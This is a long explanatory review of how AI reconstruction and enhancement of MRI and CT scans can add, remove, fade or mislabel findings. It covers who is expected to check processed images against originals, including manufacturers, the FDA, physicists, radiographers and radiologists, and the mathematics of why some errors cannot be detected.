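# Checking AI-Enhanced Medical Images Against the Original Scan: Who Does It and How Many Errors They Catch

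## What AI changes in a medical image, and what counts as the original

MRI and CT scanners record measurements from a patient's body, and a computer turns them into images for a radiologist, the doctor who interprets them. For decades the computer followed fixed formulas, but hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this process. Neural networks trained on large numbers of earlier scans fill in measurements that the scanner skipped, remove noise, sharpen detail and label anatomical structures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them for radiology, according to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by FDA staff (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026).

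The same software can also make mistakes. It can add features that aren't in the patient, remove real ones, make a real abnormality fainter, or label a bone with the wrong name. Whoever is responsible for catching these errors can do little without something to compare the image with, and what is available depends on the stage at which the AI processed it.

### A knee scan from raw data to report

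Take a patient with knee pain. A radiographer positions the knee in the scanner and runs several sequences, each of which produces a stack of images with a different contrast between tissues. Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences*, timed four conventional sequences at 13 minutes and 27 seconds. (One of the authors works for the company whose AI software the study tested.)

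During those minutes the scanner picks up radio signals, which fill a grid called k-space. A point in k-space does not correspond to a point in the knee. It holds the strength of one spatial frequency across the whole image: the centre of the grid carries broad shapes and contrast, and the outer parts carry fine detail. Once the grid is full, a standard formula, the inverse Fourier transform, converts it into a picture. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the measurement as

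$$y = Ax + n$$

where $x$ is the image, $A$ describes what the scanner does (including which parts of k-space it samples), $n$ is noise and $y$ is the recorded data.

Filling the grid takes time, so one way to speed up the scan is to leave some of it empty. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner collects a quarter of the data. The trouble is that many different images now fit the same measurements, and the software needs some further ground for choosing among them. Conventional methods choose the image that minimises

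$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term penalises disagreement with the measurements. The second, called the prior, penalises images that break a hand-written rule about what a reasonable image looks like, and $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts. AI reconstruction replaces this rule with a trained network. Developers commonly train it on pairs, with the incomplete data as input and the image from a full scan as the target. Some of the best-performing networks alternate between pulling the image back towards the measured data and cleaning it up, so the measured part of k-space still constrains the result. The network fills in the rest using patterns learned from scans of other people's knees.

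Husain and colleagues shortened their scan differently. Scanners often repeat each measurement and average the repeats to reduce noise. The team cut the repeats from two to one, and in one sequence from three to one, which reduced the scan time to 6 minutes and 45 seconds but made the unprocessed images noisier. Their AI program, SubtleMR, processes finished images from the scanner, not k-space data, and sends the results to the picture archive from which radiologists read.

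Super-resolution goes further and produces an image with finer apparent detail than the input. Manufacturers sell these functions separately, and hospitals combine them. The AI protocol in *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* used two Siemens products together, Deep Resolve Boost and Deep Resolve Sharp. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* lists Boost as a tool for cutting scan time and Sharp as a tool for improving spatial resolution. In *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025) found published reductions in scan time of 38% to 86% for products that remove noise and 19% to 96% for products that reconstruct images from incomplete raw data. They also found a product that uses the acquired series to synthesise an extra one, with a contrast that the scanner never acquired.

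Once an image exists, more software may label it by naming structures, outlining them or marking suspicious spots. *AI MSK clinical applications* reports that several picture-archive programs already include automatic naming of the vertebrae. The radiologist then reads the images, along with any labels, and writes the report. An error early in this chain passes into every later step, including analysis by any other AI.

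In CT, the scanner uses a lower dose of X-rays, and AI removes the extra noise that results. In PET, which maps a radioactive tracer inside the body, AI makes it possible to inject less tracer.

### What there is to compare with

The best original is a separate full scan, but this is mostly available only in research. Husain and colleagues scanned each patient twice in one visit, which left them with both versions for 43 patients. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the fast scan always came second, when patients had already lain in the machine for about 20 minutes and were more likely to move. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking one full scan, discarding part of the data and giving the AI the rest. Both images then show the same anatomy at the same moment. But the fast scan is then only simulated, and Fransen and colleagues caution that results from simulated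 raw data may not carry over to real scans.

Hospitals buy AI acceleration to avoid running the long scan. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, as in routine care, patients received either the standard protocol or the AI protocol, and for outpatients the choice depended mainly on which scanner was free. For a patient who had the accelerated scan, there is often no full-quality original for a radiologist to check if the image seems doubtful.

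The reduced raw data are kept for a while, and during that time a conventional reconstruction of them is the best available comparison. Research groups routinely make such comparisons. For *Deep learning-based chemical shift-artifact correction of ZTE MRI for enhanced bone depiction*, researchers retrieved the raw (k-space) data of lumbar spine scans and reconstructed them conventionally and with two AI models. The CT study *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans* reconstructed each set of raw data with filtered back projection (the classic CT formula), a more elaborate conventional method, and an AI method at three denoising settings.

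Outside research, this option can be available only briefly. UAB CINL, a university imaging laboratory, warns its users that its scanner stores raw k-space data temporarily and deletes them on a rolling basis. This is only one research site, and hospitals may well do things differently, but the raw data could be gone when a question comes up weeks later.

If the scanner collected too little data, a conventional reconstruction won't show what the AI image is missing. Delfino and colleagues demonstrate this with a brain scan that has an artificial lesion added to it. The lesion appears in both the conventional and the AI reconstruction at 4x acceleration, but in neither at 8x. The conventional 8x image looks so poor that a radiologist would discount it, while the AI image looks good enough for a diagnosis. Comparing the two would have warned a reader that there was too little data, but it would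 not have revealed the lesion.

AI that works on a finished image is the easiest to check, because its input is an ordinary image that the department can keep next to the output. But that input is still the fast, noisy scan. If a faint structure appears after denoising, it may be a real lesion that the noise had hidden or something the AI added, and the noisy input won't always show which. Someone also has to make the comparison. Husain and colleagues did not compare the processed images with the unprocessed single-repeat ones, which they list as a limitation of their study.

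The labels inside image files are less helpful than their wording suggests. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2024), part of the standard for medical image files, defines an image as ORIGINAL if a system reconstructed it directly from the sensor data, which for MRI means k-space, and as DERIVED if a system calculated it from other images. Neither definition mentions AI. Read literally, they classify an image that a neural network reconstructed from a quarter of k-space as ORIGINAL, and a conventional image that someone lightly denoised afterwards as DERIVED.

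### Four kinds of error

Researchers often call the mistakes of imaging AI hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word covers. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) finds no consensus on whether to count only structures that the AI adds or also those it removes. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, define a hallucination as any error plausible enough to fool the user, whether or not it does harm. For checking, it is sensible to include removals, since a vanished tumour is at least as dangerous as an invented one. Errors that fade a structure or misname it need their own categories.

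AI can add a finding that isn't real. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man who had an MRI of his right hip with contrast agent in the joint. The neural-network reconstruction appeared to show cartilage peeling away and widespread cartilage defects, but these were false positives. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) coarsened a CT image by a factor of four and had a super-resolution network restore it. The output contained two loops of bowel where the reference image has one continuous loop, as well as a plaque-like structure that wasn't in the reference. These errors can be seen only by comparing the output with the reference, because a network trained on real anatomy tends to make mistakes that resemble real anatomy.

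**A removed finding.** The brain lesion that disappeared at 8x is the clearest case, although the lesion was artificial. In prostate MRI, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that AI reconstruction can lose subtle findings next to the capsule, the gland's outer boundary, and so cause false negatives. The review adds that too much smoothing can also cause false positives in the inner part of the gland, by imitating the smudged appearance that radiologists take as a sign of tumour there.

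AI can de-emphasise a finding, leaving the abnormality in the image but making it harder to see. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* shows a brain metastasis in a 75-year-old man under two kinds of AI reconstruction. One of the three readers missed it on the version without super-resolution but found it on the version with it. The example shows that the choice of software can determine whether a reader sees a lesion that is present in both images, and that AI can also make a lesion easier to see. It can't show that AI made the lesion fainter than a conventional image would have, because both versions used AI.

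The line between removing a lesion and de-emphasising it is blurry in practice, but it matters a good deal for how much careful reading can help. A reader who looks more closely at the processed image may find a faint lesion, but can't find one that the image doesn't contain.

AI can mislabel a structure without altering the image itself. In *Feasibility of artificial intelligence–supported assessment of bone marrow infiltration*, software outlined the vertebrae from the first thoracic to the last lumbar on the CT scans of 35 patients. It got the anatomy right in 29. In four others it started one vertebra too low, apparently because these patients had a transitional vertebra, a common variant at the junction of the lower spine and the sacrum that makes counting ambiguous. One wrong label usually leads to others, because each label depends on its neighbours. *Automated detection, labelling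 and radiological grading of clinical spinal MRIs* therefore reports a separate score that accepts labels one level off, to allow for scans in which the whole sequence has shifted. Kwak, Ro and Kang (2025), in *Automated Detection of Lumbosacral Transitional Vertebrae on Plain Lumbar Radiographs*, link inconsistent identification of transitional vertebrae to a higher risk of operating at the wrong level.

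### Right diagnosis, recognised processing, caught error

Three numbers describe how well a person reads and checks such images. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader calls negative. Catch rate is the share of AI errors that the person notices when checking.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a reference standard, which is an independent finding about whether the patient has the condition, such as one from surgery, another type of scan or an expert panel. A reference standard is different from an original, because a full conventional scan can be a perfect original for judging what the AI changed and still not show a tear that the surgeon later finds.

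The counts in this table are invented. They describe one radiologist who examines AI-processed knee scans from 100 patients for a torn meniscus, one of the pads of cartilage in the joint.

| Invented example | Total | Radiologist's result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tear | 40 | 36 called torn | Sensitivity: 36/40 = 90% |
| Patients without a tear | 60 | 54 called intact | Specificity: 54/60 = 90% |
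| AI errors in the 100 scans | 10 | 3 noticed | Catch rate: 3/10 = 30% |

A radiologist can diagnose 90% of patients correctly and still miss 70% of the AI's errors. Some of the missed errors may be in the bone marrow, where they don't affect the diagnosis of a meniscal tear. Others may affect one sequence while the tear is obvious on another. A radiologist may also spot a false structure in the bone but overlook a real tear.

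If someone mixed these 100 scans with 100 conventional ones and asked the radiologist which were which, she might pick out 95 of the AI scans by their unusually smooth texture. She would then know that software had processed those images, but not which of the many structures in them were false or whether anything was missing. She could also distrust a particular spot and order a repeat scan without knowing that AI was involved.

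A reader who calls every scan faulty will have a perfect catch rate. Researchers who report catch rates should therefore also report how often readers flag images that have no errors.

Many studies of AI-processed images do not measure any of this directly. Husain and colleagues asked two radiologists to rate image quality, artifacts and diagnostic usefulness on three-point scales. They found no significant difference in diagnosis, which means that the readers judged both versions about equally usable. The study had no independent reference standard, so it cannot be used to calculate a sensitivity or a catch rate. Fransen and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on commercial MRI products, and none analysed hallucinations.

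Part of the reason is that a catch rate is hard to obtain. Calculating one requires the total number of errors the AI made, which researchers can know only if they have the original scan or plant the errors themselves. A hospital with just the accelerated scans can count only the errors its radiologists noticed.

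## Who is supposed to check: rules, product labels, guidance and surveys

Radiologists are the last of several people and organizations that could catch an AI error. The manufacturer, the regulator, the medical physicist who tests new equipment and the technologist who runs the scanner (in the UK, a radiographer) all come earlier. The manufacturer can get the best originals because it picks its own test cases, but it never sees the scans of the patients its product is later used on. The radiologist sees those scans but often has no better image to compare them with.

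### What the manufacturer has to show the regulator

In the US, the FDA reviews imaging software before a company can sell it. The agency sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most imaging devices are in the middle one. They usually reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it works. This means showing that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate for its stated use.

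The evidence a company submits therefore depends largely on the product's stated use. Delfino and colleagues, who work at the FDA but write in their own name, explain that many imaging products enter the market with a very general stated use, such as producing images of the whole body. For these products, the company usually submits laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality. In its guidance for MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and digital X-ray equipment, the FDA asks for sample clinical images to show that the system can produce pictures of diagnostic quality. The company generally doesn't submit evidence on how well radiologists find meniscal tears or liver tumours with the product, but it can if it wants the stated use to name a specific task.

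This is defensible, because doctors use MRI scanners for so many different questions that a separate clinical study for each would be too burdensome, as Delfino and colleagues point out. The FDA also tries to ask for the same kind of evidence from products of the same type. But this means a hospital can't treat clearance as proof that anyone has tested the software on the diagnosis it needs the software for, and Delfino and colleagues warn users not to assume so.

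An image can get good ratings and computed quality scores even if it no longer shows what the doctor was looking for, so only a test of the diagnostic task itself would reveal the loss. In the brain example from the previous section, the AI image without the lesion had a lower root mean squared error, a standard measure of how far an image departs from the reference, than the conventional 4x image that still showed it. Delfino and colleagues also cite a CT study in which radiologists rated low-dose AI images above standard-dose conventional ones but found fewer liver metastases in them, though the lower dose may be partly responsible.

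### What the clearance files contain

Companies write a summary of their evidence for each 510(k) application, and the FDA publishes it. Some summaries for recent products contain little evidence on whether the software adds or removes findings.

AIRS Medical, a Korean company, sells SwiftMR, which removes noise from finished MRI images and sharpens them. FDA (2026) cleared its latest version in July. To test noise removal, the company required the signal-to-noise ratio to rise by at least 40% in at least 90% of the test data at the lowest setting, with slightly higher targets for stronger settings. To test sharpening, it measured how much narrower the blur became in a chosen region. SwiftMR passed both tests. Tests like these show that the software removes noise and sharpens edges, but a network that also erased a few small lesions could pass them.

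GE HealthCare's AIR Recon DL works earlier, during the scanner's own image reconstruction. Its stated use covers all parts of the body and patients of all ages. According to a copy of the December 2025 summary on Innolitics, a website that reproduces FDA clearance files, one radiologist reviewed 34 earlier cases processed with a new version and judged all the images excellent. In a more useful test, GE's engineers inserted small, faint artificial objects into the raw data of four brain scans before reconstruction, then measured whether the objects were preserved. The objects kept roughly the same contrast and stood out better from the noise. Because the engineers knew which objects should appear, they could have detected it if the software had removed one. But four brain scans are a small sample for a product that hospitals can use on any part of the body.

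Subtle Medical tested its CT software on phantoms, which are test objects of known design. FDA's *SubtleHD-CT 510(k) Summary* (2026) describes simulated circular lesions in several sizes and materials. The company calculated how detectable each lesion was before and after processing, and detectability was higher after processing in every test. Radiologists then viewed the original and processed images from 270 patient cases side by side, and rated their diagnostic usefulness and any artifacts. The company's criterion was that the software should introduce no artifact that could affect diagnosis "in any image". It reports meeting this criterion based on an average score. If that average covers all the cases, a few images could still have contained such artifacts.

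Patients having a brain MRI often receive gadolinium, an injected contrast agent that makes many tumours show up bright. AiMIFY, another Subtle Medical product, uses the scans from before and after the injection to produce an image with stronger brightening. FDA's *AiMIFY 510(k) Summary* (2024) reports that three neuroradiologists examined 95 cases and checked the processed images for false lesions, among other things.

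They found false lesions in 27% of cases. In 14% of all cases, the false lesions had a major impact on diagnosis. The company attributes these to AiMIFY alone in 4% of all cases, to poor input images in 2% and to both in 8%. By that count, AiMIFY caused or contributed to a serious false lesion in about one case in eight. Blood vessels also became brighter. Readers thought the prominent vessels were likely to affect the diagnosis in about 12% of the AiMIFY cases, compared with under 4% of the standard ones.

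AiMIFY still passed its formal tests. On the formal endpoint for artifacts and their impact on diagnosis, the processed images were not significantly worse than the standard ones. The false-lesion analysis was exploratory, so no result could have made the product fail. The company ran it to decide what caution to give users.

All three readers judged that the standard image was good enough to identify the false lesions in every case. That is encouraging, but nobody measured how many false lesions they would catch in routine work. Here, they had the standard images in front of them, and the company had asked them about false lesions. AiMIFY is also unusually easy to check because the patient has had the normal dose of contrast agent and the normal scan, so a good original exists.

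### Whether the product files tell anyone to look at the original

| Product | What it does | Position on the original |
|---|---|---|
| SubtleHD-CT | Enhances finished CT images | Original stays available; the company says to treat the output as an addition to it |
| SubtleHD | Removes noise from finished MRI images and sharpens them | Original stays available |
| AiMIFY | Strengthens contrast in brain MRI | Original stays available |
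| SwiftMR | Removes noise from finished MRI images and sharpens them | An earlier version's original stayed available |
| AIR Recon DL | Reconstructs MRI images from raw data | No ordinary input image exists, because the AI works during reconstruction |

The entries for SubtleHD and the earlier SwiftMR come from Innolitics' *K243250 · Subtle Medical, Inc. · QIH · Feb 12, 2025 · Radiology* (2025), in which Subtle Medical compares the two products. The company uses the same phrase for both, "Enhanced images coexist with the original images." This describes where the files go, but it doesn't specify that a radiologist should open the original or how long a hospital should keep it.

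SubtleHD-CT has the clearest instruction. Its summary states that interpretation of the output "should be adjunctive to the original reconstructed image", so a radiologist should use the processed image to supplement the original, not replace it. The instruction is easy to miss because it appears in the middle of the device description and not in the one-sentence indications for use. The software also runs in the background with no user interface, so it can't show the two versions side by side. Its predicate, ClariCT.AI, had an optional viewer that could. To follow the instruction strictly, a radiologist would have to open both series in the picture archive for every patient.

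Neither the device description nor the indications for use of the 2026 version of SwiftMR mention consulting the unprocessed image. They describe software that automatically receives images, enhances them, and sends them to the archive or back to the scanner.

SwiftMR's new clearance covers images that the scanner manufacturer's own AI has already reconstructed, which made up 18.8% of AIRS Medical's test data. AuntMinnie's *AIRS Medical's SwiftMR cleared to work alongside OEM AI tools* gives the company's example of a GE scanner already running AIR Recon DL, where adding SwiftMR cut a routine brain scan from 15 minutes to 9. A radiologist there who compares the images from before and after SwiftMR can see only SwiftMR's changes, because AIR Recon DL has already processed both versions.

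Manufacturers give different answers on whether stacking AI in this way is safe. AIRS Medical reports that its tests found no harm to performance or anatomical accuracy. Subtle Medical validated SubtleHD-CT's measurements on conventional filtered back projection, and warns that using the product on AI reconstructions "may result in unknown performance". Both companies may be right, because their products and the scanners involved are different. A hospital that wants to combine products therefore has to read the documentation for each one.

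### After the sale

After clearance, a manufacturer must still monitor for adverse events, report corrections and recall faulty products, according to Delfino and colleagues. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to carry out surveillance of a class II or III device whose failure would probably cause serious harm. Adverse-event monitoring works only if someone at a hospital recognises and reports the software's mistake, so the manufacturer will never hear about a false lesion that everyone took for a real one.

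The software can also change after clearance. When the FDA clears some products, it also approves a plan for future modifications, which the company can then make without a new application, as the FDA explains in its letter on SubtleHD. AiMIFY has such a plan. Subtle Medical intends to retrain the network, extend it to infants and to more scanner models and contrast agents, and add an option that suppresses bright blood vessels. This option could also suppress a tumour that looks like a vessel, and the company plans to test it on such lesions. Each change comes with release notes and an updated manual. If nobody at the hospital reads them, staff may keep relying on what they learned about the earlier version.

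### The medical physicist

Before a hospital starts using new imaging equipment, a medical physicist typically runs acceptance tests on it, usually with phantoms. A phantom is in one respect a better reference than any original scan, because the physicist knows how many lesions the manufacturer built into it. A missing or extra lesion in the image is therefore an unambiguous error.

A phantom is a poor substitute for a patient, though. The targets in the SubtleHD-CT tests were circles, and a plastic cylinder full of discs gives a network little chance to make an error like that of the super-resolution network that turned one loop of bowel into two. A good phantom result is therefore better evidence that the software keeps small, faint spots visible than that it won't invent anatomy.

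Local settings also complicate the physicist's job. SwiftMR has nine levels of noise removal, including zero, and six levels of sharpening, which makes 54 combinations. A hospital's system administrator can adjust the software to suit the department, but the physicist's test applies only to the combination she tried.

In its 2021 guidance, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Society of Radiographers, the UK professional body and trade union, wants physicists to be partners in testing and governing AI, along with patients, radiographers, radiologists and oncologists. It also asks clinical practitioners to make sure that audits and quality control continue after installation. This is sensible, but an audit checks the software's performance over many patients. It might show that a product has got worse without anyone having rechecked a particular patient's images.

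### The technologist

The technologist is the first person to see the images, sometimes while the patient is still in the scanner. If something looks wrong then, the technologist can repeat the sequence. Once the patient has gone home, a comparison scan requires another appointment.

Whether the technologist sees the AI output in time depends on the product. AIR Recon DL is part of the scanner's software, so its images are the ones that appear when a sequence finishes. With SubtleHD-CT, the technologist sends off the study after the scan, and the enhanced version goes to the archive for clinical review. SwiftMR falls between the two. AIRS Medical names radiology technologists as its users, and the software can return enhanced images to the scanner, but the company designed it to run in the background to avoid interrupting their work. By default, the technologist gets a message in the corner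 of the screen when each job finishes.

Automatic labels often arrive too late for the radiographer, who has already moved on to the next patient by the time the software has outlined or named anything. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a draft standard put out for consultation in 2026, says that the AI analysis is triggered when the radiographer marks the examination as complete. The examination joins the radiologist's reading list once the analysis is finished.

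Professional guidance for radiographers is ambitious about their role and vague about individual images. The Society of Radiographers set six priorities for clinical practice:

- taking part in research on AI
- validating AI tools before use
- pointing out their limitations and biases
- auditing them over time
- continuing education
- involving patients in development

None of these calls for a radiographer to compare a processed image with its original. The society also describes a 2020 joint statement by the international and European radiographer organisations, which placed radiographers at the interface between technology and patients and outlined their part in optimising the use of AI. That statement too describes a professional role rather than a procedure for routine work.

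The society wrote in 2021 that manufacturers were building AI into imaging equipment quickly, with little thought for its effect on radiographers' practice, and that the requirement for human oversight was adding to the radiographer's role. It listed training in the risks of clinical AI as "pending", meaning that work hadn't started. The society also said that the guidance would need regular updates, so the training may well have improved since.

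### The radiologist

The Royal College of Radiologists states in its draft that radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not anyone has used AI. AIRS Medical's summary for SwiftMR similarly leaves final image review to the users. The 2026 version can automatically cut away background tissue when it makes a maximum intensity projection, a view that collapses a stack of images into one by keeping the brightest points. The company tested this function on 78 studies by comparing the software's outlines with ones that medical professionals had drawn. Users are still expected to notice if the software removes too much.

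The college's draft gives radiologists useful guidance on one kind of AI, which analyses a finished image and marks a suspected fracture or bleed. It recommends that vendors declare which abnormalities the software looked for, and its sensitivity and specificity for each. Its preferred format is marks that the radiologist can switch on and off, which keeps the unmarked image one click away. It also accepts secondary capture, a cruder format in which the marks are a permanent part of a new image, but warns that trainees can't "unsee" these marks and may anchor on them.

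For that reason the college wants trainees to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. It doesn't ask the same of qualified radiologists, and one of its six standards is that the AI analysis should be complete and available before the human reader starts. That makes sense if the software is supposed to move urgent cases up the list, but less obviously so if the radiologist is supposed to check the software independently, because experience doesn't necessarily protect people from anchoring.

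Another of the six standards requires hospitals to integrate AI "in a way that does not add extra burden to radiologists". The standard is about how AI fits into reporting systems and doesn't necessarily rule out checking, but checking takes time. A radiologist who reads the original CT as well as the enhanced one, as Subtle Medical recommends, has more images to look at than before. If she reads only the enhanced one, someone else has to find time to check it, most obviously the radiographer, whose professional body was already describing oversight as an addition to the job.

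The draft covers only AI that analyses images, so its rules on declarations and switchable marks don't apply to software that reconstructs or enhances them. This matters because a change to the image is harder to undo than a mark on top of it, such as a coloured outline around a vertebra, which a radiologist can hide. A neural network that fills in three quarters of k-space does so before the image exists, so the radiologist can't switch it off.

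### How the reader is supposed to know

A radiologist is unlikely to look for AI errors in an image she believes is conventional. Delfino and colleagues call it "essential" to know when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image, and they worry that a reader who doesn't know will make no effort to manage the risks. The DICOM labels ORIGINAL and DERIVED aren't enough to tell her, as the previous section explains. Whether readers can tell by looking has to be tested by experiment.

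The Royal College of Radiologists' draft guidance has a reasonable solution for image analysis. It encourages suppliers to store the algorithm's identity, intended use and accuracy as coded data in the patient's study, where other software can find and display them. The college accepts an attached PDF for now but would prefer coded data. The same approach could extend beyond fracture detection to reconstruction networks, with a record of the network's name, version and acceleration factor. However, a hospital could follow the current draft fully and its radiologists might still not know that a network had produced the underlying image.

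### What surveys can add

Rules and product files show what people are supposed to do, and surveys are one way to find out what they actually do. The Society of Radiographers' working group on AI surveyed diagnostic radiographers, therapeutic radiographers (who deliver radiotherapy) and students online across the UK, and received 417 responses. The survey covered their knowledge, perceptions and expectations of AI. The results are useful for planning courses, but a person's knowledge of AI is only loosely connected with whether she opens the unprocessed series before signing off a scan, and students don't sign off scans at all. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since people already interested in AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

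A survey that asked radiologists directly about checking would be more informative, but even a very large one couldn't measure how many errors they miss, because they can't report errors they didn't notice. Suppose 80% said they compare an AI image with the original whenever something looks suspicious. They could all be telling the truth and still miss most errors, because the dangerous ones don't look suspicious. Even for how often radiologists open the original, the archive's viewing records, if the hospital keeps them, are a better source than memory. Those records would show whether a radiologist opened the original and for how long, but not whether she spotted an error.

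## Why errors can be invisible: what theory and simulation show

Radiologists can miss AI errors even when they check carefully. When a scanner skips measurements, some features of the patient leave no trace in the data, and the network fills them in based on what it learned from other people's scans. If it fills them in wrongly, checking the image against the data won't reveal the error.

### What the scanner measures and what the network fills in

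The first section wrote the scan as $y = Ax + n$, where $x$ is the true image, $A$ is what the scanner does, $n$ is noise and $y$ is the recorded data. Leave out the noise for now, and call the reconstructed image $\hat{x}$. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, split it into two parts:

$$\hat{x} = A^{+}A\hat{x} + (I - A^{+}A)\hat{x}$$

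$I$ leaves an image unchanged. $A^{+}$, the pseudoinverse, turns measurements into an image without assuming anything about what anatomy looks like. For a simple MRI scanner with one receiver coil, applying $A^{+}$ means filling the skipped parts of k-space with zeros and taking the inverse Fourier transform. The first term is the part of the image that the measurements determine. The second term is the rest of the image, which in an AI reconstruction comes from the learned prior. Mathematicians call it the null-space component because $A$ turns it into zero: $A(I - A^{+}A) = A - AA^{+}A = A - A = 0$.

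Suppose a patient's image has only two pixels, with brightness 7 and 3, and the scanner records only their sum, 10. (For an image this small, the sum is the centre of k-space and the difference is the outer part, so the scanner has skipped half the data.) The pseudoinverse splits the 10 equally and gives 5 and 5. The true image differs from this by +2 and −2, which add up to zero and so don't affect the measurement.

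| Reconstructed image | Measured part | Filled-in part | Sum | Mismatch with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 (correct) | 5, 5 | 2, −2 | 10 | 0 |
| 5, 5 (bright spot erased) | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 7 (bright spot on the wrong side) | 5, 5 | −2, 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 8, 4 (everything too bright) | 6, 6 | 2, −2 | 12 | 2 |

Developers often argue that an image is faithful by applying $A$ to it and measuring the mismatch with the scan data, $\|A\hat{x} - y\| / \|y\|$. This data-consistency check rejects the last image in the table but gives the true image, the one with the erased spot and the one with the misplaced spot the same perfect score. Networks that repeatedly adjust the image to fit the measured data can avoid the error in the last row, but this doesn't help them choose among the first three images.

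Real scanners use several receiver coils, which partly make up for skipped measurements, so $A$ has to describe the coils too. Noise can also swamp a feature that the scanner registers only weakly, leaving it effectively unmeasured. But the basic point still holds. Mai and colleagues point out that faster scans leave a larger null space, so a good data-consistency result is least reassuring at the highest acceleration.

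The measurements can't show whether the filled-in part of an image is correct, but this doesn't mean it is usually wrong. The correct image has a part that the measurements don't capture, and every accelerated scan would lack fine detail if that part were not filled in.

### Mapping the hallucinations

If the errors are in the filled-in part, it makes sense to look for them there. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) proposed two kinds of hallucination map, one for each part of the image.

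The map for the measured part is the measured part of the AI image minus the image that the pseudoinverse produces from the data. For the image that was too bright, this gives (6, 6) − (5, 5) = (1, 1). Calculating it doesn't require knowing what the patient really looks like, so in principle it could be done for any scan whose raw data still exist. But this is the less useful map, because developers can prevent the errors it shows by forcing the output to agree with the data.

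The map for the filled-in part is the AI's version minus the true version. For the image with the spot on the wrong side, this gives (−2, 2) − (2, −2) = (−4, 4), which locates the error exactly. But the calculation requires the true image, which a hospital relying on the fast scan doesn't have.

Bhadra and colleagues defined the map to be zero wherever the method filled in nothing, because they wanted the plain pseudoinverse image, which uses no prior, to count as free of hallucinations. The image with the erased spot therefore gets a blank map. A trained network will hardly ever fill in exactly zero, so a lost lesion would usually still show up on the map, but a blank map doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

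To test the maps, Bhadra and colleagues simulated brain scans at an acceleration factor of 3. They trained a network on 2,500 adult images, then tested it on 69 other adult images and 69 images from a study of epilepsy surgery in children. They compared it with two methods that use no training images. In the regions the maps marked, the network's median structural similarity (1 is a perfect match) was 0.84 on the adult images, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. On the children's images it was 0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76, so the network had lost its advantage. In one of the children's images, it also produced distinct false structures that the other two methods didn't.

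The simulated scanner had one coil and left out much of the physics, so these figures are weak evidence about any product. They do suggest that filled-in anatomy is most likely to be wrong in patients who differ from those in the training set, and such patients often have the unusual anatomy that the scan was supposed to show.

### From stress tests to limits

Concern about such errors spread in 2020, when Antun and colleagues, a team led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen, published stress tests of six networks for MRI and CT. Physics World's *AI-reconstructed medical images can’t be trusted* (2020) describes three kinds of test. In one, the researchers made changes to the input that were too small to see but produced artifacts in the output. In another, they added small letters and playing-card symbols to the images. One network reproduced these details, while the other five at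 least blurred them, in some cases almost removing them.

In the last test, the networks received more measurements than they had been trained on, which should have improved their images. Surprisingly, only one of the six improved. Another stayed the same, three produced worse images, and the sixth could not accept the extra measurements.

Physics World reported at the time that hospitals weren't yet using such techniques. Hospitals now use them, but results for six early research networks don't automatically apply to current products. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether classical methods are more stable than neural networks. In the paper's own tests, standard quality scores did not reliably reveal false details.

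*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), which Hansen co-wrote, argues that better networks can't completely remove hallucinations, because hallucinations can arise from missing measurements without any flaw in a particular network.

Suppose the two-pixel scanner measures one patient with a bright spot (7, 3) and one healthy patient (5, 5), and both kinds of image are realistic. Both patients produce the measurement 10. If the software outputs (7, 3), it is correct for the first patient but invents a spot in the second. An output of (5, 5) erases the first patient's lesion, though it is correct for the healthy patient. A compromise of (6, 4) halves the real spot's contrast and gives the healthy patient a faint false one. More training doesn't help, because the software receives the same input for both patients and can't tell them apart.

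Iagaru and colleagues generalize this in a theorem about software whose images look realistic and fit the data. Roughly, such software adds a false detail to one patient's image exactly when it is too accurate on patients who have that detail. This can happen only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurements. High accuracy on a test set therefore doesn't prove that the software is safe, because software can achieve it on ambiguous cases by favouring one answer.

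They also prove that such software can't transfer a false detail larger than the worst-case kernel size, which is roughly the largest difference between two realistic images that fit the same measurements. If the scanner collects enough data, that difference is small, and so are the possible hallucinations. However, they prove that small false details are unavoidable for broad classes of software, including software that fits the data and gives nearly the same answer each time.

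To calculate these limits, researchers need a model of the scanner and a collection of realistic images, but not the patient's true image. The collection is the weak point, because a limit calculated from images that don't include a rare tumour isn't reliable for a patient who has one.

### Why a lost infarct hardly changes the score

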